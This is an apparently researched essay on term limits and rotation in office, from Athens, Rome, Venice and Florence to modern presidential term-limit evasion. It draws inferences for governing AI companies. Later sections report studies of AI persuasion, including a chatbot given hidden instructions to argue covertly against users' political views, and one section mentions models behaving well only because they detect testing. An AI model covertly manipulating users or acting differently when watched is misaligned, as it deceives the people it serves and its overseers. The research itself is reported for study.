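According to Ober, annual turnover also educated the men who served. He follows an imaginary councillor from Prasiai, a coastal village with about 180 adult male citizens, which sent three men to the Council each year. This man knows the other two from home, but he has to work closely with 47 strangers from his tribe, some from the city and some from inland farming districts, and then with the 450 councillors from the other tribes.

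The councillor gains standing by putting people in touch. He learns about pottery exports from city men and olive growing from farmers, and he finds out who can be trusted on which subjects. After a year he takes what he has learned home, and someone else from the village starts to learn. Ober adds that one-year terms stopped the Council from developing a self-serving culture, and that its rules had to stay simple enough for each new intake to master.

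In a comparison of about 200 Greek city-states, democracy did not guarantee success. But over some 300 years of Athenian history, wider participation was associated with greater military strength, more public building and better social programmes, and the increase in participation came first. *Democracy and Knowledge* (2009), Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of the book in which Ober developed the argument, describes yearly turnover as an apparent obstacle to efficient routines, but reports Ober's view that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

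*A More Perfect Monument*, another review, published in The New Republic, points out that Ober's argument depends on two claims: that Athens did better than its rivals because of its participatory institutions, and that its success did not depend on outside factors such as income from its empire. The timing helps Ober, since participation grew before the Athenians had an empire. But many other things changed in the same period, and he has no account by a real councillor to compare with the imaginary one.

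Even if he is right about Athenian democracy as a whole, it is harder to tell how much the short terms helped. Councillors met strangers because each village had a quota of seats, and they would have met them with three-year terms too. But one-year terms opened three times as many seats over the same period, so more villagers could bring home what they had learned.

### Rome: laws on tenure

The Romans elected two consuls every year to lead the government and command the armies, and either could block the other. Pina Polo (2025) explains in *Cursus Honorum*, a collection of studies on Roman political careers, that the Romans regarded office as an honour and never considered paying those who held it. That excluded any man who had to work for a living, and no woman could stand. By the first century BC voters were filling more than forty posts a year. Magistrates gave up office after a year,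 but former magistrates stayed in power as a group because they belonged for life to the Senate, which determined policy at home and abroad.

In Livy's account in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), the Roman dictator Mamercus Aemilius proposed in the 430s BC to cut the term of the censors, who registered citizens and assessed their property, from five years to eighteen months. He argued that liberty was safest when "those who held great powers did not hold them long", and that an office without clear limits on its authority should have a limited term. After the law passed, he resigned his dictatorship to show that he meant it.

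The censors took revenge by multiplying his tax assessment by eight and removing his right to vote. The punishment shocked leading patricians, even though they disliked the new law, because each expected to spend far more of his life under censors than as one. Livy wrote four centuries later, however, and historians have doubted his account of the law's purpose. It may instead have been meant to give the censors enough time for a growing workload.

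In 310 BC a censor named Appius Claudius refused to leave office when his eighteen-month term ended. In a speech reported by Livy, a tribune, one of ten officials who protected the common people, asked whether Appius thought he alone was exempt from the limit. The tribune then ordered his arrest. Six other tribunes supported the arrest, but three sided with Appius, which was enough to block it, and he stayed in office.

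A Roman law of 342 BC required former consuls to wait ten years before re-election. In 217 BC, with the Carthaginian general Hannibal in Italy, the Romans suspended the law. They could then re-elect any former consul as often as they pleased for as long as the war in Italy lasted.

The Romans returned to the old practice before the war was over. Hans Beck, in his chapter in Pina Polo's collection, counts only three men who held a second consulship between 207 and 180 BC, each more than ten years after his first. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen likewise found no further exemption from the interval in the decades after the war. The suspension had applied to every former consul and had been tied from the start to an event everyone could recognise.

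The *lex Villia annalis* of 180 BC introduced minimum ages. Before it, a successful young man could rise very quickly. In a chapter on how the Romans gave out offices without respect to age, Machiavelli cites Valerius Corvinus, who became consul in his twenty-fourth year. The usual modern reconstruction of the later rules, based on the careers of known politicians, puts the minimum age at 39 for a praetor, the rank below consul, and 42 for a consul, with at least two years between the major offices. With the ten-year interval as well, a man who became consul at 42 could not hold the office again until he was about 53.

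Beck disputes the view, often found in textbooks, that the law started a fixed career ladder, pointing out that the Romans had already been regulating careers for nearly two centuries and went on changing the rules afterwards. From 197 BC they elected six praetors a year but only two consuls, so at most one praetor in three could become consul. Rivals spent more and more on public games to win votes, and in 187 BC the Senate capped the cost of one politician's games at 80,000 sesterces. On this reading, the limits on office were one of several ways Roman nobles controlled competition among themselves.

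### Rome: how the limits failed

In an emergency a consul could name a dictator, who held supreme command for at most six months. Romans admired dictators who, like Mamercus, resigned as soon as they finished their task. After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years.

The more dangerous exception to annual terms was the extended command. In 326 BC a consul's year in office ended while he was besieging the Greek city that is now Naples, and the Romans let him keep command of the army, acting in place of a consul, until he had finished. This became common as the Romans conquered provinces overseas, since a commander who had to go home every year could hardly fight a long war in Spain.

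In the middle of the second century BC the Romans banned second consulships altogether, but they then made exceptions for individuals. Gaius Marius was consul in 107 BC, and voters elected him again for every year from 104 to 100 because Germanic tribes had destroyed several Roman armies and he seemed the best man to stop them. The exception of 217 BC had applied to all former consuls, but voters renewed this one year after year for Marius alone. Marius also recruited soldiers who owned no property. When they left the army, they depended on their general to get them land.

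In 88 BC the Assembly took the command of a war in Asia Minor away from one of the consuls, Lucius Cornelius Sulla, and gave it to Marius. Sulla refused to hand over his legions and marched them on Rome. After a second civil war he became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, had his enemies killed and rewrote the constitution. His laws restored the minimum ages and the ten-year interval, and he then retired. But Sulla's example had shown ambitious generals that an army could override such laws. In 70 BC Pompey, who had legions near the city, became consul at 35 without having held any of the lower offices.

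Julius Caesar received a five-year command in Gaul, later extended by another five. By the end he had a large, experienced army and enemies who intended to prosecute him once he no longer held a post that protected him. In January 49 BC the Senate ordered him to give up his army, and he invaded Italy. He was dictator for eleven days that year, then for a longer term, then for ten years. In early 44 BC he became dictator for life, and senators killed him within weeks.

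Caesar's heir, Augustus, refused the title of dictator. He let the Romans go on electing consuls every year, but he kept control of most of the legions, and the people who held office no longer governed Rome.

### Venice

Venice's head of state, the doge, served for life, but the Venetians constrained him with officials who served much shorter terms. History Walks Venice's *Chronology of major Venetian state institutions* dates the first of these bodies to 1033, when two councillors, later increased to six, began serving for a year at a time to keep a check on the doge.

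Venetian nobles usually elected an old man as doge, which shortened his time in office without a formal limit. According to the University of Oxford's *The Proud Oxymorons of Venice’s Parliamentary Culture*, he had important ceremonial duties and some sway over other nobles, but otherwise little power. Each new doge swore an oath listing what he could not do, such as open letters from foreign rulers without his councillors. The nobles revised the oath between reigns. In later centuries, inspectors reviewed a doge's conduct after his death and could fine his heirs.

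The Council of Ten guarded the state against plots. History Walks Venice's *State institutions of the Republic of Venice* traces the council to 1310, after a failed conspiracy, and describes its members as ten nobles serving one-year terms. In 1355 Doge Marino Falier plotted to overthrow the nobility's government and make himself prince. The Ten and other leading nobles tried him and had him beheaded within days. In 1457 the Ten made Francesco Foscari, then in his eighties, resign after 34 years as doge.

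Much of the daily work of government fell to the *savi del Consiglio*, or sages of the council. There were six of them. They prepared the agenda of the Senate, drafted its resolutions and supervised the results. Each served for six months, followed by a waiting interval of the same length. New members arrived three at a time:

| Group of three | Takes office | Leaves at the end of | May return, at the earliest |
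|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 October | March | 1 October |
| B | 1 January | June | 1 January |
| C | 1 April | September | 1 April |
| D | 1 July | December | 1 July |

Two groups were always in office together. When group B started in January, group A had served three months and had three left. So every newcomer joined three colleagues who already knew the current business, and no single election could replace more than half the board.

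The waiting interval also determines how many people a rotating body needs. With *S* seats, terms of length *T* and a waiting interval of *W*, the smallest possible pool is

*S* × (*T* + *W*) / *T*.

For the *savi* this gives 6 × 12 / 6, or twelve people. The same twelve nobles could legally have filled the board forever, with six in office and six waiting. In Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), a republic that Venice strongly influenced, the rector served for one month and could not return for two years, so that single post needed at least 25 men. A waiting interval that is long compared with the term brings more people into office, but short terms alone may not.

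The Venetian rule was even looser in practice, because it barred nobles only from the post they had just left. A leading noble could spend his six months away as a ducal councillor or on the Council of Ten and then return.

All these men came from a hereditary nobility, which very few new families joined after 1297. Its adult men sat in the Great Council, which elected the doge and most other officials. Around 1500 they numbered roughly 2,500 and ruled a city of more than 100,000 people. They shared power with one another, much as Aristotle had advised members of a ruling class to do.

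The arrangement lasted until 1797, when Napoleon's army threatened the city and the Great Council voted to dissolve itself. It plausibly lasted so long because each noble family expected a share of the offices and would have lost that share if another family had seized control. But trade also made the nobles rich, and the lagoon protected them from invaders, so the rules on tenure can't be the whole explanation.

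### Florence

Florence had the shortest terms. Its government, the Signoria, consisted of eight priors and a standard-bearer of justice, all serving two-month terms. It had two advisory colleges, one with twelve members who served for three months and one with sixteen who served for four. Based on the numbers in Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, the city had to fill 150 places a year, 54 in the Signoria and 48 in each college. After the Black Death it had only about 50,000 inhabitants.

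From 1328 the Florentines chose these officials by lot from a vetted pool. A commission voted, ideally every five years or so, on which guild members were fit to serve. Slips with the names of those who passed went into purses kept locked in the church of Santa Croce. At each election an official drew names in front of the current government. He passed over anyone who had served too recently, had a close relative in office, owed taxes or was too young, and he kept drawing until every seat was filled.

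The system excluded women, most of the old noble families, and labourers who had no guild. Shopkeepers and craftsmen in the fourteen minor guilds got two of the eight priors, and the other six came from the seven major guilds of merchants, bankers and professionals. In 1378 workers without a guild revolted and won a purse of their own, which was used for one election before their opponents regained control.

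Anyone whose name was in a purse could be drawn, so the lot threatened whichever group was in power. Short terms made draws frequent, which gave every regime a strong reason to control the list of names. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of the names belong to a regime's opponents. They have about a 10% chance of winning at least five of the nine seats in one draw, and with six draws a year, about a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the regime's friends vet the names and reduce the opponents' share to 5%, the yearly chance falls to about one in 5,000.

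As early as the 1340s, well before Medici rule, Florentine officials called *accoppiatori* sometimes preselected the candidates for office. From about 1387, half of the priors from the major guilds came from a special small purse, which held the names of men the ruling group considered loyal.

In September 1433 the group then in power banished Cosimo de' Medici, a banker who led its rivals. A year later a draw produced a Signoria that favoured him. It took office on 1 September 1434 and summoned a general assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a commission with emergency powers. By 29 September the commission had recalled Cosimo. It then exiled his leading opponents, and a new round of vetting decided whose names went into the purses for future draws.

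For the next sixty years Cosimo, his son Piero and his grandson Lorenzo dominated Florence, though Brown University notes that they seldom held office. *Accoppiatori* who supported them decided whose names could be drawn, so they did not need to change the Signoria's terms of office or stop the drawing of names. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023), an article on Cosimo and the *balìa*, attributes the family's dominance to those emergency commissions and to its control of the electoral lists. The Medici were also among the richest families in the city, and many Florentines owed them money or favours.

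A prior who served for two months had little chance to resist the Medici, because he had hardly learned the job before he left. Whether he ever returned depended on the people who managed the purses from which names were drawn for office. The family could wait, since no rule limited how long someone could be its head. In 1478, conspirators trying to bring down the regime attacked Lorenzo de' Medici and his brother Giuliano in the cathedral. They killed Giuliano, but Lorenzo escaped and kept control.

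The Florentines expelled the Medici in 1494 and tried to close this route. They gave the choice of officials to a Great Council of more than 3,000 members, using electors who could not take office themselves. In 1502 they decided that changing the head of government, the standard-bearer, every two months was too unstable, and elected Piero Soderini to the post for life. He fled in 1512, when a Spanish army was camped nearby. The Medici returned and brought back the drawing of lots, under the control of their own party. In 1532, after the family had been expelled again and the city besieged, their supporters abolished the Signoria and recognised Alessandro de' Medici as duke.

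### What separated success from failure

Short terms alone do not prevent one person or family from dominating a government. Florence had the shortest terms of the four and ended up with a duke. Venice avoided one-man rule even though its doges served for life. Limits on time in office can also last when most people are barred from holding it, since the Venetian nobles kept to theirs for five centuries while excluding nearly everyone else.

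A better predictor is how much armed support outgoing officials could keep. Damasias and Falier had too little to resist removal, while Sulla and Caesar had legions willing to fight the Senate. The prospect of a trial after leaving office gave Athenian officials a reason to behave, because they could not avoid it, but it gave Caesar a reason to start a war.

Enforcement worked best when the office-holder had not chosen the enforcers. An Athenian official could not pick his jury, and a doge did not appoint the Council of Ten. The support of just three tribunes allowed Appius Claudius to outstay his term. The Medici influenced the choice of everyone who might have stopped them, so they did not need to overstay.

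Applying these patterns to advanced AI is an inference. If they do carry over, someone leaving office could use model weights or voting shares as Sulla used his legions, and a founder who decided who was eligible for a rotating board could rule from behind it, as the Medici did.

Florence is enough to show that short terms sometimes fail. The conditions under which limits on tenure work are much less certain, because there are only four cities and they differed in so many other ways. Roman armies spent years abroad on a scale that hardly any Venetian noble's forces matched, and foreign troops helped to end the Florentine republic in both 1512 and 1530. Historians also know the outcomes before they look for causes, and most other Greek and Italian cities left too few records for comparison. Testing whether limits work requires many more cases, which modern constitutions supply.

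## Do term limits stop modern leaders from entrenching themselves?

The politicians who argued over the US constitution in 1787 and 1788 knew the histories of Athens and Rome, and they disagreed about whether to limit how long a president could serve. The draft set a four-year term with no limit on re-election. Its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, thought this was a step backwards, because the existing charter, the Articles of Confederation, barred anyone from sitting in Congress for more than three years out of any six.

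One Anti-Federalist, writing as Brutus, argued that voters seldom remove a long-serving official unless he has done something outrageous, and hardly ever for lack of ability. He wanted senators to serve one term and then stay out for perhaps three years. At New York's ratifying convention, Gilbert Livingston warned that senators who never went home would become strangers to ordinary people. Melancton Smith added that turnover would bring more of the country's talent into government. Thomas Jefferson expected voters to re-elect any president who was allowed to run, which would let him serve for life. Virginia's convention asked for presidents to serve no more than eight years in any sixteen, but the Constitution took effect without a limit.

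Alexander Hamilton, who had told the constitutional convention that a president should serve for life, subject to good behaviour, answered the Anti-Federalists in *Federalist 72* (1788). Some of his objections to term limits concern lost experience, but two concern how a president behaves when he knows he must leave office. Hamilton argued that a greedy president who hopes for re-election has a reason to hold back, because he could lose years of salary and honours in a scandal: "his avarice might be a guard upon his avarice". Without that hope, he will take as much as he can before his term ends.

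Hamilton also warned that an ambitious president who must leave the country's highest office for good will be more tempted to risk everything to keep it than one who could stay by doing the job well. He also disliked the thought of several former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts". Researchers can now check both predictions against the record of many countries.

### The Twenty-second Amendment

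George Washington left after two terms, and no president won a third until Franklin Roosevelt did in 1940. Roosevelt won a fourth in 1944 and died in office. In 1951 the states ratified the Twenty-second Amendment, which bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice". A vice-president who takes over with more than two years of a term left can win only one election afterwards, so the longest anyone can normally serve is ten years.

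Because the amendment restricts election, lawyers have looked for ways someone could become president without being elected. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) recounted a suggestion by the Yale law professor Akhil Reed Amar. Two running mates could swap the presidency and vice-presidency by resigning and appointing each other, which might keep one of them in power for up to sixteen years. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from the vice-presidency, but scholars disagree about whether that closes this loophole. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) examined such loopholes after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise.

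During 2026, Donald Trump, whose second term ends in January 2029, sometimes claimed a right to a third term and sometimes said he had none. He wore a "Trump 2028" hat at a dinner in July, and Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) reported in August that he called the law against a third term "very strong". By the end of that month he was talking more openly about life after the presidency, according to PBS News' *Trump still suggests he may seek a 3rd term* (2026). In October he said he believed he had the right to run, according to von Lehe's *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power* (2026). Free Press Journal's *I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance* reported that he said on a podcast before the November midterms that he would like to run, but acknowledged that the Twenty-second Amendment prevents it.

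Changing the amendment would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states, which is out of reach while the parties are so evenly matched. But talk of a third term can discourage people who might succeed a leader, even if the leader never gets one, because they have little reason to start building support if they think the leader may stay. Roll Call quoted a professor who said that Roosevelt's "hedging" kept other Democrats "frozen" in 1940.

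### How often presidents get past a limit

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, made the first worldwide survey of attempts to evade term limits that includes failed ones. They identified 234 occasions in 106 countries from 2000 to August 2018 when a president's last permitted term was due to end. For each country, they used news reports and academic work to write a memo on what the president had done in the preceding years. They counted an attempt if the president took a formal step, such as proposing an amendment or going to court. They also counted less formal efforts if the president took concrete steps and the proposal caused serious unrest, but they excluded jokes, including several by Trump.

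They found 60 attempts, about one for every four occasions. They also give a rate of one-third among incumbents who reached the end of their term, which is presumably higher because it leaves out presidents who died or lost office early. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of those who reached the end tried to stay. All the leaders who overstayed were men, and in 46 of the 60 attempts the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

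| Route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a placeholder successor | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |
| **All routes** | **60** | **40** |

Presidents got past the limit on 40 of the 234 occasions, or about one in six. That is less often than the famous cases suggest, but it doesn't show that limits caused the other presidents to leave. Some would have retired or lost the next election anyway. Presidents are also most likely to obey a limit in countries with strong courts, parties and newspapers, and those institutions would restrain a long-serving president too.

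None of the 60 leaders openly ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to how clear term limits are. A government can jail critics and still claim to respect free speech, but everyone can tell when a president has stayed past the limit. China's leaders routinely violate the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it, but they amended the presidential term limit rather than ignore it.

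### The routes round a limit

In late February 2018 the Chinese Communist Party published a list of constitutional amendments, including one that let presidents serve any number of five-year terms. About two weeks later, 2,958 of the 2,964 representatives in the national legislature voted for the package, and two voted against. Xi Jinping, who would otherwise have had to step down in 2023, began a third term that year. The survey leaves this case out because his second term had not yet ended.

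China's constitution limited the presidency to two terms, but it set no such limit on the posts from which Xi mainly rules, general secretary of the Communist Party and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. His predecessor gave up those two posts only because of custom. By ending the presidential limit, the amendment removed the one formal deadline that might have prompted Xi to hand over all three posts.

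Across the survey, presidents who tried to abolish term limits succeeded in all sixteen cases, while those who sought just one more term failed in eleven of fifteen. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the most powerful presidents sought abolition and weaker ones tried something more modest, not because asking for more made success more likely. Three presidents had the rule changed for themselves alone. In Rwanda, Paul Kagame gained an extra seven-year term, after which he may serve two more five-year terms. That could keep him in office until 2034, about 35 years in total.

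Courts have been surprisingly willing to help leaders evade term limits. Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua persuaded judges that the limit violated his human rights, and something similar happened in Honduras and Bolivia. A 2020 Defense One article by three members of the survey team recounts these cases and calls courts "remarkably pliant". In February 2016, about 51% of Bolivian voters rejected an amendment that would have let Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court ruled the following year that he could run anyway. He claimed victory in 2019 but resigned after protests over the count and a call from the army's commander to step down. The survey's one clear case of a court stopping an evasion attempt is Colombia, where judges prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010.

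A leader can obey a term limit and keep ruling by using a placeholder successor. By 2008, Vladimir Putin had served two consecutive terms as Russia's president, the most the constitution then allowed. He backed Dmitry Medvedev for president, became prime minister himself, and took the presidency back in 2012. But this approach depends on the successor's loyalty. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa supported his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, in the 2017 election. Moreno soon turned against him and called a referendum in which voters restored the two-term limit, preventing Correa from returning as president.

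The simplest method is to delay the election. Joseph Kabila's second and last term as president of the Democratic Republic of Congo ran out in December 2016. Officials said they could not update the voter register in time, the constitutional court ruled that he could stay until a successor took over, and the election took place two years late. Kabila left office in January 2019. The table counts an attempt as a success if the leader stayed past the deadline, even if he later left.

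Leaders have kept using these methods since the survey ended, sometimes one method after another. In El Salvador, judges appointed by Nayib Bukele's allies ruled in 2021 that he could seek a second consecutive term, despite a constitutional ban. After he won it, the legislature abolished the limit in July 2025.

All five routes have plausible counterparts at a frontier developer, though this is an inference from politics to companies. A founder with enough votes could amend the company's rules or install a loyal successor. A chief executive could delay a handover by arguing that changing leaders during a dangerous training run or a race with a rival would be reckless. Outsiders would find that hard to dispute, because the company would hold the evidence.

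### Why attempts fail

Fifteen of the forty amendment attempts failed, and in twelve of those cases the president met unexpected resistance. Four of these presidents gave up quickly. The other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents, and caused major unrest.

In Paraguay, where a president may serve only one term, President Horacio Cartes seemed certain in 2017 to win a constitutional amendment allowing re-election. His party had solid majorities in Congress, and two former presidents from other parties supported the amendment because they wanted to run again. The Senate approved it after Cartes's allies changed the rules of procedure. Thousands of people then protested in the capital, some set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died. The Catholic Church, journalists and opposition parties joined the campaign against the amendment. Cartes announced in a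 letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run, and Congress voted the amendment down.

Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso had been in power for 27 years when he tried to extend his rule in 2014. Protesters burned the parliament building on the day of the vote, and he fled the country.

Versteeg and colleagues offer two reasons why leaders misjudge the public. People who fear a government tell pollsters and officials that they support it, so a ruler can't be sure how popular he is. A proposal to lift a term limit also gives scattered opponents a shared cause and a shared date. Students, priests and business owners may agree on little else, but they can all object to the same vote. A clear limit is therefore useful even when judges won't enforce it, because everybody learns at the same time that the leader is trying to stay.

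The scholars conclude that opponents should put their effort into broad coalitions rather than lawsuits. That seems right for the countries in the survey, but it is hard to rely on when designing a new rule, because mass protest is dangerous and can't be written into a constitution. Popular leaders may also face no protest. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions for Kagame to stay, though it is hard to know how freely they signed.

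At an AI company, the employees may also side with the incumbent. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Many of those employees owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. The public would have more reason to object to a leader who overstays, but it has no vote in the company and may not know that a term has expired.

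Drafters of constitutions have tried to make term limits harder to remove. Tunisia's 2014 constitution prohibited any amendment that would increase the length or number of presidential terms. President Kais Saied replaced the entire constitution in 2022. The new one kept a two-term limit, but replacing a constitution can remove even a clause that nobody may amend.

Some term limits let leaders return after a waiting interval. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey such a limit, and that the interval gives rivals time to grow stronger. They therefore doubt that the American lifetime ban after two terms is the best model. Putin left the presidency on time in 2008, which supports their first claim, but no rival became strong because he controlled the government throughout the interval. For rivals to grow stronger, the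 interval presumably has to bar the former leader from every powerful post, which Venice's did not.

Hamilton's prediction about ambition fits this record fairly well. Many leaders who face a limit do try to escape it, and some have used violence. But his case is weaker when limits are compared with having none. A president who would break a limit to stay in power would presumably also stay if there were no limit, and the opposition would have no deadline to rally around. Limits may even make coups less likely, because ambitious rivals who expect a vacancy have less reason to plot one.

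Mexico is the best example of that bargain. The Institutional Revolutionary Party governed for some seventy years, during which each president served a single six-year term. No president could entrench himself, and other politicians in the party could wait for their chance, but people outside the party had almost no chance, much like Venetians outside the nobility.

### What leaders do in their last term

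Hamilton's other prediction, that a leader with no hope of re-election will behave worse, has stronger evidence. In 1995, the economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case tested it on US governors from 1950 to 1986, comparing those who could run again with those barred by term limits. When a limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again, taxes and spending rose, and incomes in the state fell. Republican governors showed no such clear pattern.

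Higher spending isn't necessarily misconduct, since a governor in his last term may be doing what he thinks is right after years of worrying about voters. Corruption is less ambiguous, and Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied it among Brazilian mayors in a 2011 paper. Brazil's federal government chose towns by public lottery and sent auditors to examine their accounts. Ferraz and Finan used the auditors' reports to estimate how much money each mayor had diverted. Mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term could run for reelection.

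Mayors who could run again stole 27% less than mayors in their second and last term. The difference remained when Ferraz and Finan compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. They made this comparison because second-term mayors have had longer to learn how to steal and may be better politicians.

The gap was larger where courts were less likely to punish a corrupt mayor and where residents had less access to information. This suggests that the threat of prosecution can partly substitute for the hope of re-election in deterring corruption. The Athenians relied on the same threat when they audited departing officials.

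Another study of US governors, by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011), compared those who had served equally long, to separate the incentive of reelection from the effect of time in office. Economic growth was faster, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. The evidence that term limits weaken the incentive to perform well is thus reasonably consistent, but it comes from local and state governments, whose leaders don't command armies.

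A term limit's severity determines how much of the time a leader lacks that incentive. Suppose each holder may serve two terms and wins the second with probability *p*. On average a holder serves 1 + *p* terms, of which *p* are last terms, so the share of terms without a re-election incentive is

*p* / (1 + *p*).

If, hypothetically, 60% of holders win a second term under a two-term limit, then 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5%, of all terms are served by someone who cannot be re-elected. Under a single-term rule, the share is 100%. Short, unrepeatable terms are the strongest protection against one person's entrenchment, but they also remove the hope of re-election.

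This implies that if AI trustees could each serve only once, something other than the prospect of another term would have to discipline them, such as an audit with penalties at the end of the term or the power to remove a trustee halfway through. This is again an inference, and it works only for misconduct that can be punished afterwards. Although a Brazilian court can order a mayor to repay money, no court could recover model weights that a departing trustee had copied and published.

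### Does AI strengthen incumbents?

Incumbents have advantages that make term limits attractive, including fame, loyal appointees and control over public money. AI could add to these advantages if it helped incumbents change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people. In most of their experiments, people in Britain rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

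The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

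Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as much as true ones.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

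These participants had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a government or company might do in secret. They built a chatbot similar to the popular ones, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

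Eight weeks of covert persuasion increased support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

The two experiments are compatible because AI is very persuasive once someone sits down for an argument, but hardly anyone does. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered the subject, even after Velez and colleagues had added an economics story and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did encounter it usually got a sentence or two in passing. They were slightly more likely to think the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

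A one-point shift in opinion can still decide a close vote. In Gabon's 2016 election, the official count gave the incumbent, Ali Bongo, 49.8% against 48.2% for his main opponent, so a switch by fewer than one voter in a hundred would have reversed the result. In Bolivia's 2016 referendum, Morales needed about 1.3% of voters to change sides. He would still have lost if every voter had used a chatbot that moved opinion one point in his favor, and if only half had used it, he would have gained half a point. These calculations assume that an American result on a subject few people care about would carry over to a bitter contest about a president, where Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect.

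A determined government could go further than the experimenters did. It could train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it to, feed it biased sources, or make it raise politics constantly. Constant political talk would be easy to notice, and outside auditors could compare a chatbot's answers over time. But a government that controls the country's chatbots and newspapers could deny auditors access and keep their findings out of the news.

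Whether AI favours incumbents also depends on who else has it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. They also describe a less familiar danger, in which both sides have equal access to the best systems but the companies that supply them decide which positions the models will argue for. In that case, whoever controls the AI has the advantage. That might be a politician's ally, a rival, or a chief executive who wants to escape their own term limit.

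A leader who wants to stay in office may find AI more useful for surveillance than for persuasion. Most of the failed amendments in the survey failed because presidents misread the public, and a government that could analyse millions of private messages would make that mistake less often. It might drop a proposal or arrest the organisers before a protest began. This is speculative, as is the more extreme possibility that AI could replace the soldiers and officials a ruler needs, but either would weaken the popular resistance that has protected term limits better than courts have.

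## Does rotation cost too much expertise?

Even when everyone obeys a term limit, the people who leave take their experience with them. This was one of Hamilton's objections to presidential term limits, and it applies more strongly to advanced AI.

Someone deciding whether to release a new model has to judge evidence that few people understand. They need to know what the safety tests measured, whether the results will hold for millions of users, and whether the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Few people have made such a decision, so experienced replacements are scarce. Mistakes may also be permanent, whereas a new legislator who votes for a bad budget can help correct it the next year.

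### The argument from skill

The classic version of this objection comes from Book VI of the *Republic*, in which Plato imagines a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They praise anyone who helps them seize the ship and call everyone else useless. They don't realize that a true pilot must study "the year and seasons and sky and stars and winds". By this reasoning, giving every sailor a turn at the helm would be fair but would probably sink the ship.

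Andrew Jackson, the US president from 1829 to 1837, took nearly the opposite view of government work. In his *First Annual Message to Congress*, he defended rotation by arguing that public duties were, or could be made, "so plain and simple that men of intelligence may readily qualify themselves". He also thought that long-serving officials came to treat their posts as property and to tolerate conduct "from which an unpracticed man would revolt". He concluded that the country lost more by keeping them in office than it gained from their experience.

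The claim about simple duties was doubtful even for the clerks and customs collectors of 1829, and it fits AI very badly. But Jackson's point about habit applies to skilled work too. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on its booster rockets after earlier flights and gradually come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A newcomer might have found the damage more alarming, but might not have noticed it without some knowledge of rockets.

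Plato's ship needs a qualified pilot, but the pilot can change. Officers on real ships take turns on watch, which works because each of them has learned to navigate and tells the next one what has happened. Skill at steering also doesn't give a pilot the right to choose the destination. Whether a model could help someone make a weapon is largely a technical question. But a brilliant researcher has no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear in return for better medicine, because that isn't largely a technical question.

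So the argument from skill rules out choosing AI trustees at random from the whole population and leaving them to manage alone. Whether it also rules out rotation among capable people depends on how much worse institutions perform when they have to leave.

### What US states lost

The largest body of evidence comes from US state legislatures. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the 1990s, and six later dropped them. This let researchers compare states with and without limits. In *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, the political scientist Thad Kousser argues that this is a much better test than comparing Athens with Rome, because the states have similar institutions and fairly similar societies.

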